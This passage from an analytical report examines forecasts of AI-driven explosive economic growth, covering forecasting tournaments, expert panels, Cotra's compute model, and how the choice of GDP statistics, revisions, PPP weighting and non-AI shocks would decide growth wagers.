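This method can't produce explosive growth, whatever inputs an economist chooses. Even if AI could do every task, firms automated all of them and labour cost nothing, the formula would give a gain of 57%, or about 4.6% a year over ten years. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out the feedback that drives explosive growth in Davidson's analysis, in which AI workers produce more AI workers and better technology. A low estimate from it is reasonable evidence about growth over the next decade if AI remains limited, but almost no evidence about growth in an economy where AI does nearly all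 work.

The estimates are also not all independent. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, based on work by Goldman Sachs and by Baily and colleagues, and calculated what that would do to output.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a range of published forecasts from 0.1% to 30% extra growth a year. The upper figure matches Cunningham's entry for GATE, so the range mixes estimates for limited AI with simulation results. It is much wider than the range of most economists' views.

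The economists' forecasts can be roughly compared with calculated estimates of AI's effect on growth. In both periods, their unconditional forecast is half a percentage point above their forecast for slow progress, a gap close to the OECD's figures for the United States. For the late 2040s, their forecast for rapid progress is 1.5 points above the one for slow progress, the same as Goldman Sachs's estimate from 2023. But Goldman Sachs assumed AI that could take over about a quarter of current work, doing only moderately difficult tasks and no outdoor or physical work. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most tasks, and robots can do every job in an advanced factory. The slow scenario already includes some benefit from AI, so 1.5 points understates the total effect the economists expect, though that total is still about as large as Goldman Sachs's estimate.

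## Long-range tournaments and expert panels

Karger and colleagues paid forecasters for their time because nobody can score the forecasts before 2030. In an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute tried to reward accuracy on questions that run to 2100. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity from nuclear weapons, disease, climate change and AI. One of its questions was about unusually fast growth in world output.

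### How the tournament worked

Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. The superforecasters had good records in tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project, mostly on political and economic questions that settled quickly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a competition sponsored by an American intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015 demonstrated that some people forecast much better than others. The experts each worked on at least one of the tournament's subjects, and fewer than half of the experts who answered the main questions about AI specialised in it.

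Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters in online groups with other superforecasters, and experts in groups with other experts. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated the questions again before revising their answers. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

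For the distant questions, the organisers paid people according to how well they predicted another group's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A drawback of reciprocal scoring is that someone with an unusual reason to expect explosive growth earns more by entering the answer that others are likely to give.

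Few people changed their minds despite the prizes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. But the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the handful of AI experts grew by 35%. Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

### The chance of a 15% year

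The growth question was whether, by 2100, real world GDP in some year would "exceed 115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year". Growth is therefore measured against the previous peak, and any cause counts. The 15% threshold is half the 30% that Davidson uses for explosive growth. Anyone who is consistent must think 30% growth no more likely than 15% growth, so each group's median answer is also an upper limit on its median probability of explosive growth.

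After the tournament, the organisers sent participants a survey with the same question and some related ones. The table gives medians from both.

| Event | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: a 15% year by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% | 25% |
| Survey: a 15% year by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Survey: a 15% year by 2070, described as "transformative AI" | 3.75% | 16% | 15% |
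| Survey: AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change, by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Tournament: Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| The same, by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

The superforecasters' median of 2.75% is well below Davidson's lower bound of 10%, even though his threshold is twice as high. The AI experts' 25% looks close to his central estimate, but it comes from only five people. In the survey, the median forecast of 23 AI experts was 5%, not far above the superforecasters' 3%.

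The survey answers are also inconsistent. A year of 15% growth by 2070 would also count as one by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower. Yet the AI experts' median probability was 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. If the same 23 people answered both questions, some must have contradicted themselves, because consistent individual answers would produce consistent medians. The label "transformative AI" may have made them think about AI, while the question about GDP may have made them think about past growth. The superforecasters' answers barely depended on the wording, which makes their low figure a more reliable record of what they believed.

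The survey was also less careful than the tournament because the organisers didn't pay for accuracy and participants didn't discuss their answers. It also ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some people answered before the release of ChatGPT and others after.

Dividing a group's median probability of rapid growth by its median probability of AGI gives a rough idea of how much growth the group expected from AI. If a year of 15% growth could happen only after AGI, the superforecasters' tournament answers imply a chance of at most about 4% (2.75 / 74.8) that such growth follows AGI by 2100. The survey's definition of AGI is much stronger and requires cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative. The survey's figures for 2070 give ratios of 29% for superforecasters (3.75 / 13), 64% for all experts and 75% for AI experts. These ratios are only approximate,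 because the person with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on another. But they suggest that "AGI" meant something much weaker in the Bostrom question, perhaps a system that talks and reasons well without replacing most workers.

### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's calculation

Three other tournament questions concerned the price of computing, spending on the largest AI experiment, and improvements in algorithms. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute used the answers to replace the corresponding trends in Cotra's biological anchors model, but kept her estimates of how much computing a transformative system needs.

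| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' medians |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

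The doubling time for spending made the biggest difference. The largest training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million at the superforecasters' rate and about $1 trillion at Cotra's. Many forecasters had started from current costs and applied a modest multiple, whereas Cotra worked backwards from what a company might pay for a system that could transform the economy.

With the superforecasters' median forecasts as inputs, the chance that a large enough training run is affordable by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090. The chance by 2050 is 32% with inputs from the fast end of their range and 7% with inputs from the slow end.

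The exercise helps identify which disagreements about computing matter most, but the superforecasters did not themselves forecast 2090. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance that the required computing will be affordable by 2070. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance of a year of 15% growth in world output by then. The gap is partly due to definitions, since Cotra's event doesn't require a measured acceleration in growth. Hadshar also thinks the forecasters would probably reject some of the model's assumptions, especially its estimates of how much computing is required.

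The tournament questions also do not match Cotra's inputs exactly. Superforecasters estimated the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The question on algorithms concerned only image recognition.

Some of the superforecasters' predictions proved wrong within months. By 2023 a training run had already cost more than their median forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024, and computing was cheaper than the low end of their 90% range. Some forecasters had used old data and predicted future prices above what chips already cost. Cotra's forecast of computing prices was also too pessimistic, but closer.

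### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
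| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. An earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in the experiment's first year, AI experts and superforecasters both predicted too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

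Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology, though both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, far less than the 320,000 tonnes superforecasters predicted and the 600,000 experts predicted. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate only on AI.

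Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Applied to world output, both rules would predict growth of about 3% indefinitely, but their success on such questions is weak evidence about whether growth will depart from its trend.

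The Forecasting Research Institute found that all the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were close to zero. The more accurate forecasters therefore don't favour either side of the long-range debate. Nobody has a track record of forecasting growth decades ahead.

The errors on AI are a reason to raise the superforecasters' probability of advanced AI, but how much that should raise their growth forecast depends on what they expect AI to do. If a reader raises their probability of labour-replacing AI by 2070 from 13% to 60% and keeps the survey's ratio of 29%, the chance of a year of 15% growth by 2070 rises to about 17%. With the tournament's ratio of 4%, the chance of such a year by 2100 would be about 4% even if AGI were certain to arrive. Benchmark scores can't show which ratio is better, because they measure what AI can do, not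 its effect on output.

### Growth per person out to 2122

Metaculus ran a separate project in 2022 called "Forecasting Our World in Data", after a website that publishes long-run statistics on living standards. Forecasters predicted 30 measures for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Anyone on Metaculus could enter the tournament, and a private group of about 20 "Pro Forecasters" answered 20 of the questions. The Pros all ranked in the top 2% of the site's forecasters and had forecast at least 75 questions that had since settled.

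Both groups answered RyanBeck's question on growth in real world GDP per person. The Pros' median was 3.1% for 2023 and 2.8% for 2025, compared with 2.8% and 2.6% from the public tournament. Part of this small gap may come from aggregation, since Metaculus reports a simple median for the Pros but gives more weight to public forecasters with better records. For 2025, the IMF at one point projected growth of 3.2% in total output, and its October 2026 estimate was 3.5%. Subtracting population growth of about 0.9% gives 2.3% to 2.6% per person, so the Pros were probably a little too high and the public tournament was closer. The IMF's projections, which the Pros used as a starting point, would have been about as accurate.

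The groups' reasoning differs from official projections only for the later dates. For 2032, most Pros expected past trends to continue, and some expected a boost from automation. For 2052, they discussed a "light take-off", and some expected world GDP per person to reach about $60,000, which requires average growth of 4.2% a year. For 2122, most expected the typical country to be about as advanced as Scandinavia is now, while some calculated growth as high as 40% a year.

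Metaculus equates that last figure with output per person 78,000 times today's level. The two numbers don't match if the rate applies to the whole century. Growth of 40% a year for 100 years would multiply output per person by about 400 trillion. A 78,000-fold rise would take about 34 years at that rate, or a century at about 12% a year. Both rates would be explosive by ordinary standards, but only 40% exceeds Davidson's threshold.

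Forecasters gave average annual rates, and a single 30% year would add less than one percentage point to a 30-year average. The project's charts also show only the middle half of the forecasts, so a group could give explosive growth a 20% chance without it appearing in the charts.

The growth and population questions allowed for catastrophe, but Metaculus would annul most of the others if humanity died out or industrial society collapsed. On the population question, forecasters suggested a 16% chance that fewer than 500 million people would be alive in 2122. The median growth forecast can therefore look ordinary even if forecasters see substantial chances of both collapse and extraordinary wealth.

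Metaculus offered $8,000 in prizes for accuracy on the 2023 questions and another $8,000 for 2025. For the three later dates it offered $4,000 for good comments and nothing for accuracy. The accuracy prizes therefore covered only years in which almost nobody expected AI to change world growth.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a panel in 2025 to follow opinions as AI changes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. The 339 experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology.

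Superforecasters no longer give later dates than experts for advanced AI. In spring 2026, panel members estimated when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens by 2100. The median was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given 2060 and experts 2046 for a system that passes a set of tests, including passing as human in a two-hour conversation. Because the two definitions differ, the dates don't show how far either group moved.

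A later survey in 2026 covered growth in advanced and developing economies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expect growth in advanced economies to double if AI progress is rapid. Those economies have recently grown by a little under 2% a year, so doubling would mean 3% to 4%. The 38 superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast similar growth for the United States under rapid progress, at 4% a year in the late 2040s.

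These newer answers suggest that underestimating AI was not the only reason for the low growth forecasts of 2022. Many forecasters of the same kinds now expect highly capable AI around mid-century, but their median growth forecast is still far below 15%. A median, however, gives little information about the chance they assign to much faster growth.

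## The statistics that would settle the questions

A published estimate of world output will usually settle a forecast of 15% or 30% growth. National statistical agencies estimate their own countries' output, and international organisations convert those estimates to a common basis, fill the gaps and combine the results. Each step involves choices that hardly matter when growth is 3% but could shift the estimated growth rate by several percentage points when it is near 30%.

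### The main series

Question writers usually specify data from the World Bank's World Development Indicators, the IMF's World Economic Outlook or the United Nations' national accounts. Historical comparisons use two academic databases, the Penn World Table and the Maddison Project. Bets on American growth use data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA).

Some of these series convert currencies at market exchange rates. Others use purchasing power parity (PPP) rates, which equalise the price of a common basket of goods across countries.

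| Series | Coverage | Prices | World figure | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 217 economies, from 1960 | 2015 dollars | Sum at 2015 exchange rates, including estimates for missing countries | About 6 months |
| IMF | 197 economies, from 1980 | Each country's own base year | Average growth rate, with PPP or market-rate weights | 3 to 4 months |
| United Nations | Over 200 countries and areas, from 1970 | 2015 dollars | Sum at 2015 exchange rates | About a year |
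| Penn World Table 11.0 | 185 countries, 1950–2023 | 2021 PPP dollars | None; users add up the countries | About 2 years |
| Maddison Project 2023 | 169 countries to 2022, a few from the year 1 | 2011 PPP dollars | Output per person times population | New editions every few years |
| BEA | United States, quarterly from 1947 | Chained 2017 dollars | – | About a month |

The World Bank's series suits questions about the highest earlier level of output, because it gives output as levels. The Bank removes inflation from each country's output and converts the result at the exchange rates of a single year, as Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains. Our World in Data updates its copy of the series later than the Bank updates the original. Its February 2026 version ends with 2024, and the next is due in February 2027.

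According to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the IMF doesn't report world output at constant prices in a common currency, so anyone who uses its data to settle a question about output relative to an earlier peak has to multiply growth rates. World output fell by 2.7% in 2020 and rose by 6.7% in 2021, which put it 3.8% above its 2019 level (0.973 × 1.067 = 1.038). The IMF's growth rates at market exchange rates give a rise of 3.3%, and the World Bank's figures give 3.5%. One trader, commenting on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single*, put the same rise at 2.6%.

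The IMF publishes world output at current prices, but growth in this total is easy to mistake for real growth. At market exchange rates, the total rose from $86.2 trillion in 2020 to $98.4 trillion in 2021, an increase of 14.2%. That is close to the 15% threshold in the 2022 tournament, but real growth at market exchange rates was only 6.5%. Inflation and a weaker dollar account for the rest.

### Market exchange rates and PPP

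World growth is a weighted average of national growth rates:

world growth = Σ wᵢ × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is growth in country i and wᵢ is that country's share of world output at the start of the year. Haircuts, rents and bus fares cost much less in poor countries, so market exchange rates understate how much those countries produce. PPP rates correct for this and give poorer countries more weight.

Suppose the world consists of a rich country with output of $80 trillion and a poorer one with output of $20 trillion at market exchange rates. Prices in the poorer country are a third as high, so its output is worth $60 trillion at PPP.

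| | Share at market rates | Share at PPP | Growth in an ordinary year | Growth in an AI boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 80% | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Poorer country | 20% | 43% | 5% | 5% |
| World, at market rates | – | – | 2.6% | 33% |
| World, at PPP | – | – | 3.3% | 25% |

In the boom year, a question with a 30% growth threshold resolves "yes" if world output is measured at market exchange rates and "no" if it is measured at purchasing power parity (PPP), although nobody disagrees about what either country produced.

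The official figures for 2025 differ for the same reason. The growth tables in the IMF's April 2026 *Statistical Appendix* (2026) show growth of 1.9% in advanced economies and 4.4% in emerging and developing ones. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2024), advanced economies produced 58.8% of world output in 2024 at market rates but only 40.2% at PPP. Combining these numbers gives:

- at market rates, 0.588 × 1.9% + 0.412 × 4.4% = 2.9%
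- at PPP, 0.402 × 1.9% + 0.598 × 4.4% = 3.4%

Both results match the world growth rates the IMF published in April. The World Bank's 2.7% for 2025 also uses market exchange rates. The remaining gap of 0.2 points probably reflects different national estimates and exchange rates from different years. Small gaps matter more in long bets, because half a percentage point a year compounds to about 10% of output over 20 years.

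A boom might also begin in only one or two countries. The next table uses the IMF's 2024 shares of world output and assumes that output everywhere else grows by 3%.

| Where the boom happens | Share of world output, market rates | Share, PPP | Growth needed there for a 30% world year, market rates | Growth needed, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.5% | 15.0% | 105% | 183% |
| United States and China | 43.1% | 34.1% | 66% | 82% |
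| All advanced economies | 58.8% | 40.2% | 49% | 70% |

If American output doubled in a year, world output would grow by about 29% at market rates and 18% at PPP. The doubling would easily settle the MacAskill–Moll wager, but a question that requires 30% growth in world output would still resolve "no" under either method.

### Old and new prices

Real growth also depends on which year's prices statisticians use to value each product. The choice makes little difference when relative prices change slowly, but AI could quickly make some products very cheap.

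Suppose a country produces $10 billion of computing services and $90 billion of everything else. The next year it produces ten times as much computing at a tenth of the price, while the quantities and prices of everything else stay the same. At the old prices, output rises from $100 billion to $190 billion, or 90%. At the new prices, the first year's output is worth $91 billion and the second year's $100 billion, so growth is about 10%.

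BEA takes the geometric mean of the two results, which here is 44%. It then links each period's growth to the next, a method called chaining. Some other countries fix their prices for years. The country notes in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) list China's accounts at 2015 prices and Brazil's at 1995 prices, neither of them chained. A computing boom in a country with old fixed prices would therefore tend to look larger than the same boom in the United States. None of the growth questions on Metaculus or Manifold described earlier adjusts for this.

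### Revisions and new price surveys

World growth figures keep changing after their first publication. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) projected growth of 3.2% for 2025. The estimate was 3.4% in April 2026 and 3.5% in October 2026, according to 耿 and 刘's report for China's Xinhua news agency, *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%* (2026). The IMF's figure for 2023 was 3.3% in October 2024, 3.5% a year later, and 3.3% again by April 2026.

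Some of these changes happen because national data arrive late. In April 2026, the latest official output figure for the Central African Republic was for 2019, and IMF staff had estimated the figures for later years. Figures that the IMF marks as "actual" can also change.

A revision of 0.2 percentage points changes a 3.3% growth rate by about 6%. A revision of the same proportion at 30% growth would be 1.8 points, enough to lower a first estimate of 31% to about 29%. Revisions to earlier years also matter when a question is about growth from an earlier peak. If growth is first estimated at 31% and statisticians later raise the old peak by 2% without changing the new level, growth falls to 28.4%. Both levels must come from the same edition of the data, or a change of method between editions could look like growth.

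PPP weights also change. They come from price surveys by the International Comparison Programme, which now runs every three years, according to the United Nations (2025). The current round is for 2024. When the IMF adopted the results for 2021, its figure for the American share of world output in 2024 fell from 15.6% to 15.0%, and its figure for Russia's share rose from 2.9% to 3.6%. World growth for 2023 to 2025 stayed the same to one decimal place. But if American output grew by 183% in a year and output elsewhere grew by 3%, world growth would be 31.1% with the old American share and 30.0% with the new one.

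Between surveys, the IMF updates each country's PPP rate by the country's inflation relative to American inflation. Inflation in the country's own currency cancels out, leaving

growth of PPP output in current dollars = (1 + real growth) × (1 + US inflation) − 1

World output at PPP rose 6.3%, from $197.8 trillion in 2024 to $210.3 trillion in 2025. Dividing out real growth of 3.4% leaves about 2.8% for American inflation. Dividing the IMF's current-dollar PPP series by an index of American prices therefore gives an approximate real PPP total, as long as all the figures come from the same edition.

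### When the data stop

An upheaval large enough to settle these questions could also interrupt the statistics. The IMF has left Syria out of its figures since 2011 for lack of adequate data. Its figures for Ukraine exclude areas under occupation or affected by fighting. Most of its figures for Venezuela since 2018 are its own estimates.

These gaps are small on a world scale, but a large country might also stop reporting. The IMF normally calculates a group's growth only if it has data for at least 90% of the group by weight. China accounts for 19.6% of world output at PPP and the United States for 14.6%, so losing either country's data would push world coverage below 90% unless IMF staff made their own estimate.

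The World Bank's rule for filling gaps in its data could hide a boom. According to the Bank's *Methodologies*, if no more than a third of a total is missing in a benchmark year, it usually estimates the missing values from the relationship between the available data and the total in the previous estimate. Suppose that American output doubles, growth elsewhere is 3%, and the United States publishes nothing that year. If the Bank applied the rule mechanically, it would estimate American growth at 3% too, and measured world growth would be 3% instead of about 29%.

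Politics can also interrupt a series. BEA normally publishes three estimates for each quarter, about one, two and three months after the quarter ends. The federal government shutdown in late 2025 delayed the first estimate for the third quarter until 23 December and reduced the number of estimates from three to two. The MacAskill–Moll wager relies on the third estimate in close cases, so a similar shutdown could leave the parties arguing over which release counts.

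### Fallback rules compared

| Question or wager | Data source | Revisions | If the data are unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 30% in a year before 2035 | World Bank, IMF, UN or another credible institution | No rule | The question's author can exclude unreliable sources |
| MacAskill–Moll | BEA's quarterly real output per person | No reopening after settlement; third estimate in close cases | Neutral arbiter |
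| Barnett–Caplan | None in the published terms | No rule | No rule |
| Karnofsky–Caplan | Caplan's judgment of what is "plausible" | Not needed | Backup judge if either man dies or becomes incapacitated |

The Manifold question can resolve "yes" on any source's figure, and no source takes priority. Suppose that true growth is 29% and that each institution's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single institution would have about a 25% chance of reporting more than 30%, and the chance that at least one of three independent institutions does so would be 58%. In practice their errors would be correlated, because they use much of the same national data, but their estimates could differ by far more than 1.5 points if some used market exchange rates and others used PPP.

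The question also has no rule about projections, which the IMF prints beside past figures and to the same number of decimal places. If the IMF's October 2034 edition projected 31% growth for 2034, the question's author would have to decide whether that counted.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* has the most precise terms of the four. They specify the BEA series and the price index used to remove inflation, and an arbiter decides the matter if BEA abandons the series. The parties haven't chosen the arbiter, so they may have to agree on one while already in dispute.

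A well-specified clause for a 30% year before 2050 might read as follows:

- **Event:** real world output in some calendar year up to and including 2049 is more than 1.3 times its level in every earlier year.
- **Data:** the World Bank's series at constant dollars and fixed exchange rates decides. Both levels come from the same edition, and projections don't count.
- **Date:** the deciding edition is the first one published at least 18 months after the year ends. If it shows growth between 28% and 32%, the edition a year later decides instead. Later revisions change nothing.
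- **Substitutes:** the IMF's growth rates at market exchange rates come next, followed by the UN's series. They apply if the Bank publishes no figure within 30 months of the end of the year, or if its own estimates for missing countries make up more than 10% of the world total.
- **Arbiter:** a named person or organisation, with a named successor, decides on the balance of evidence if no series is available by the end of 2052.
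- **Cancellation:** the parties recover their stakes if no arbiter can act.

A question writer who cares more about the volume of goods than their value at market exchange rates could use PPP instead, naming a PPP series and stating how to handle new price surveys. Both measures would still miss the unrecorded production that Karnofsky's wager leaves to Caplan's judgment.

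## Events other than AI that could settle a growth question

Data can show that output grew, but not why. Kiely's Metaculus question asks only whether world output doubles within four years, and the 2022 tournament's question about a year of 15% growth counts growth from any cause, whereas Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires software to cause the acceleration. A recovery from war or a new source of energy could therefore settle a growth question as "yes" even if AI remained unimportant, and a disaster could settle one as "no" even if AI had transformed production.

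### Crediting the growth to software

A question writer could add the words "because of AI", but somebody would then have to decide what caused the growth, and one objection to Cotra's definition is that nobody could. Historians still disagree about how much of the Industrial Revolution to credit to coal, machinery, trade or political institutions, partly because these causes depended on one another. Software already raises the same problem. Banks and airlines couldn't operate without it, so today's 3% growth depends on it, but few people would say it causes all of that growth.

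It can be difficult to separate AI's contribution to growth from that of another technology. Suppose that world growth would be 3% with neither advanced AI nor cheap fusion reactors, 8% with AI alone, 6% with the reactors alone and 25% with both. Together they add 22 percentage points, but removing AI would lower growth by 19 points and removing the reactors would lower it by 17, so the contributions measured this way add up to 36 points.

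A judge could ask instead whether growth would have stayed below the threshold without AI. If the threshold is 20%, it would have here, but it would also have stayed below 20% without the reactors. The test shows that AI was necessary but not that it was the main cause, and the judge would have to guess how the economy would have grown without AI. A question about output alone avoids this dispute, but growth that has nothing to do with AI then counts too.

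### Recovery from a collapse

If output falls by a fraction f and returns to its old level within a year, growth in the recovery year is f / (1 − f). After a 30% fall, a full recovery gives 43% growth from the trough, even though output is no higher than at the earlier peak. A full recovery within a year produces 6% growth after a fall of 5.7%, 15% growth after a fall of 13%, and 30% growth after a fall of 23%.

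The 2021 recovery from the pandemic is the clearest recent example of an event other than AI that could settle a growth question. The IMF's October 2025 figures use purchasing power parity weights, and its April 2026 tables also give growth at market exchange rates.

| Source | 2020 | 2021, from 2020 | 2021, from 2019 | Yearly average, 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, PPP weights | −2.7% | 6.6% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
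| IMF, market rates | −3.0% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| World Bank | −2.8% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 1.7% |

About half of the growth in 2021 was recovery, and average growth over 2020 and 2021 was well below normal. Forecasters could see this at the time. In June 2021 the World Bank expected growth of 5.6% that year, which The Pioneer's *Global economy expected to expand 5.6% in 2021, says World Bank* (2021) reported as the fastest pace after a recession in 80 years. But the same forecast, in the Bank's *The Global Economy on Track for Strong but Uneven Growth* (2021), put output for the year 3.2% below its pre-pandemic projection.

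This rebound affects at least one long-range forecast. Metaculus users are predicting the highest growth rate the world economy will reach in any single year of this century. If growth is measured from the previous year, as the question's title implies, the answer can't be lower than about 6.5%, the rate in 2021. A quarter of the forecast's probability lies below 7.2%, just above that minimum.

Erdil and Besiroglu measure growth from the highest earlier level so that a quick recovery from a crash doesn't count, and the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* do the same. The title of the Metaculus question about 30% growth after human-level AI doesn't mention an earlier peak. A forecaster who goes by the title alone would have to allow for recoveries, including recovery from a disaster that AI caused.

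Averaging growth over several years gives only limited protection against a rebound from a slump. A ten-year period that starts at the bottom of a slump includes the whole recovery and none of the fall. If output fully recovers from a 30% fall within one year and then grows by 3% a year for nine years, the ten-year average is 6.4%. A fall of about 27% would push the average past 6%.

War can also raise output above its earlier peak. American output grew by 17–19% a year from 1941 to 1943 as factories turned to war production, and each year set a new record. A similar mobilisation before the end of 2033 could win the wager on American growth for MacAskill's side without AI. Such rapid growth would be harder to achieve now, because the United States entered the 1940s with many workers and factories idle after the Depression. World output would rise by less than American output if the war destroyed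 production elsewhere.

### Whether a recovery has ever passed the ordering test

Christiano's test compares a four-year doubling of world output with a one-year doubling, and an economic recovery could in principle settle it. If war halved output and the world rebuilt within four years, output would have doubled from its lowest point, which would be a slow takeoff on a literal reading of the test.

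AI Impacts searched the historical record for a more general version of the event, a doubling of world output with no earlier doubling within a period four times as long. It found two cases, and neither was a recovery.

The less certain case, between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, depends on an extrapolation. Output doubled in those 6,000 years, so AI Impacts needed to know whether it had ever doubled in 24,000 years or less before then. Late in the period before 10,000 BCE, output took about 15,000 years to rise by $0.6 billion, and a doubling required a rise of $1.8 billion. At that rate a doubling would have taken 45,000 years, or longer if growth had been slower at first.

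The closest example of a recovery is the doubling of output in the three centuries after 1300, which followed a decline between 1100 and 1300. It is not on the list because of an earlier doubling. AI Impacts suggests that growth after a decline may be a different kind of event from the ones it was looking for.

No recovery in the series has passed the test, though one came close. The estimates for early periods are centuries or millennia apart, so they would miss a collapse and recovery that lasted only decades. At 3% growth, output doubles in about 23 years, so a modern recovery would pass only if output doubled in less than six years, with no earlier doubling within four times that period. World output would first have to fall by nearly half.

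### Revised accounts and relocated profits

Measured output can also jump without any increase in production, when a country revises its accounts. In April 2014 Nigeria changed the base year of its accounts from 1990 to 2010. The new estimate of its output was $509.9 billion, 89% higher than the old one, according to the Economic Commission for Africa's *Nigeria's new GDP a sign of progress in shaping Africa's narrative* (2014). The revision moved Nigeria ahead of South Africa as Africa's largest economy. ODI, a British research institute, reports that the largest additions were in communications, trade, manufacturing and property.

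Nigeria's revision of its output figures added about $240 billion, or 0.3% of average world output in the decade to 2017. Even that small rise should not appear as growth, because statisticians revise earlier years too. Nigeria's figure for 2010, for example, rose by 59.5%. A false jump appears only if someone compares a revised figure with an unrevised one for an earlier year.

A revision to output estimates can't plausibly produce 30% measured world growth. World output at market exchange rates would appear to rise by 37% if every emerging and developing economy raised its output estimate by 89% in the same year and nobody corrected the earlier figures. New price surveys, which change countries' PPP weights, have had little effect on measured world growth so far.

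Ireland's statistics office first reported that the country's real output rose by 26% in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets there. Production that depended on those assets then counted as Irish, even when the work was done abroad. A wager on 15% growth in Ireland would have paid out, even with a peak clause.

Ireland produced about a third of 1% of world output, so the jump added less than 0.1 percentage points to world growth. The true effect should be smaller, since profits that move into one country's accounts should leave another's. Relocation is also unlikely to settle a wager on US growth, because a 15% rise there would take about $4.4 trillion of extra output a year.

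### Catch-up growth, energy and other inventions

Poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting technology already in use elsewhere. China's output grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, as Davidson notes. If all emerging and developing economies matched that for ten years while advanced economies grew by 1.9%, world growth would average about 5.6% at market exchange rates and 7.0% at PPP. Such a boom could settle a question about a ten-year average of 6% if output is measured at PPP, but it would fall far short of 15%.

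A single year of 6% growth can happen without AI. The background to a Manifold question lists 6.58%, in 1964, as the highest annual rate in modern records. That rate, reached long before AI had any effect on output, is less than half of 15%.

Guyana's output grew by more than 60% in 2022 as new offshore oil fields increased production, but the country accounted for less than 0.02% of world output. Suppose energy makes up 8% of the cost of everything the world produces. Halving the price of energy would then raise world output by about 4%, according to the method Acemoglu applied to AI, and free energy would bring a one-time gain of about 8%. People would find new uses for cheap energy, which could make the total gain much larger. But they would have to build the power stations and factories first, so a 30% rise in world output in one year is very unlikely.

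Davidson mentions several technologies that could restore the old link between output and population, including artificial wombs and genetic engineering. Growth would speed up only slowly, because a child born in 2030 wouldn't start work until about 2050. Even a workforce that doubled every 25 years would grow by only 2.8% a year. Whole-brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains, could multiply much faster. They would also be software, so growth they caused would arguably meet Cotra's definition.

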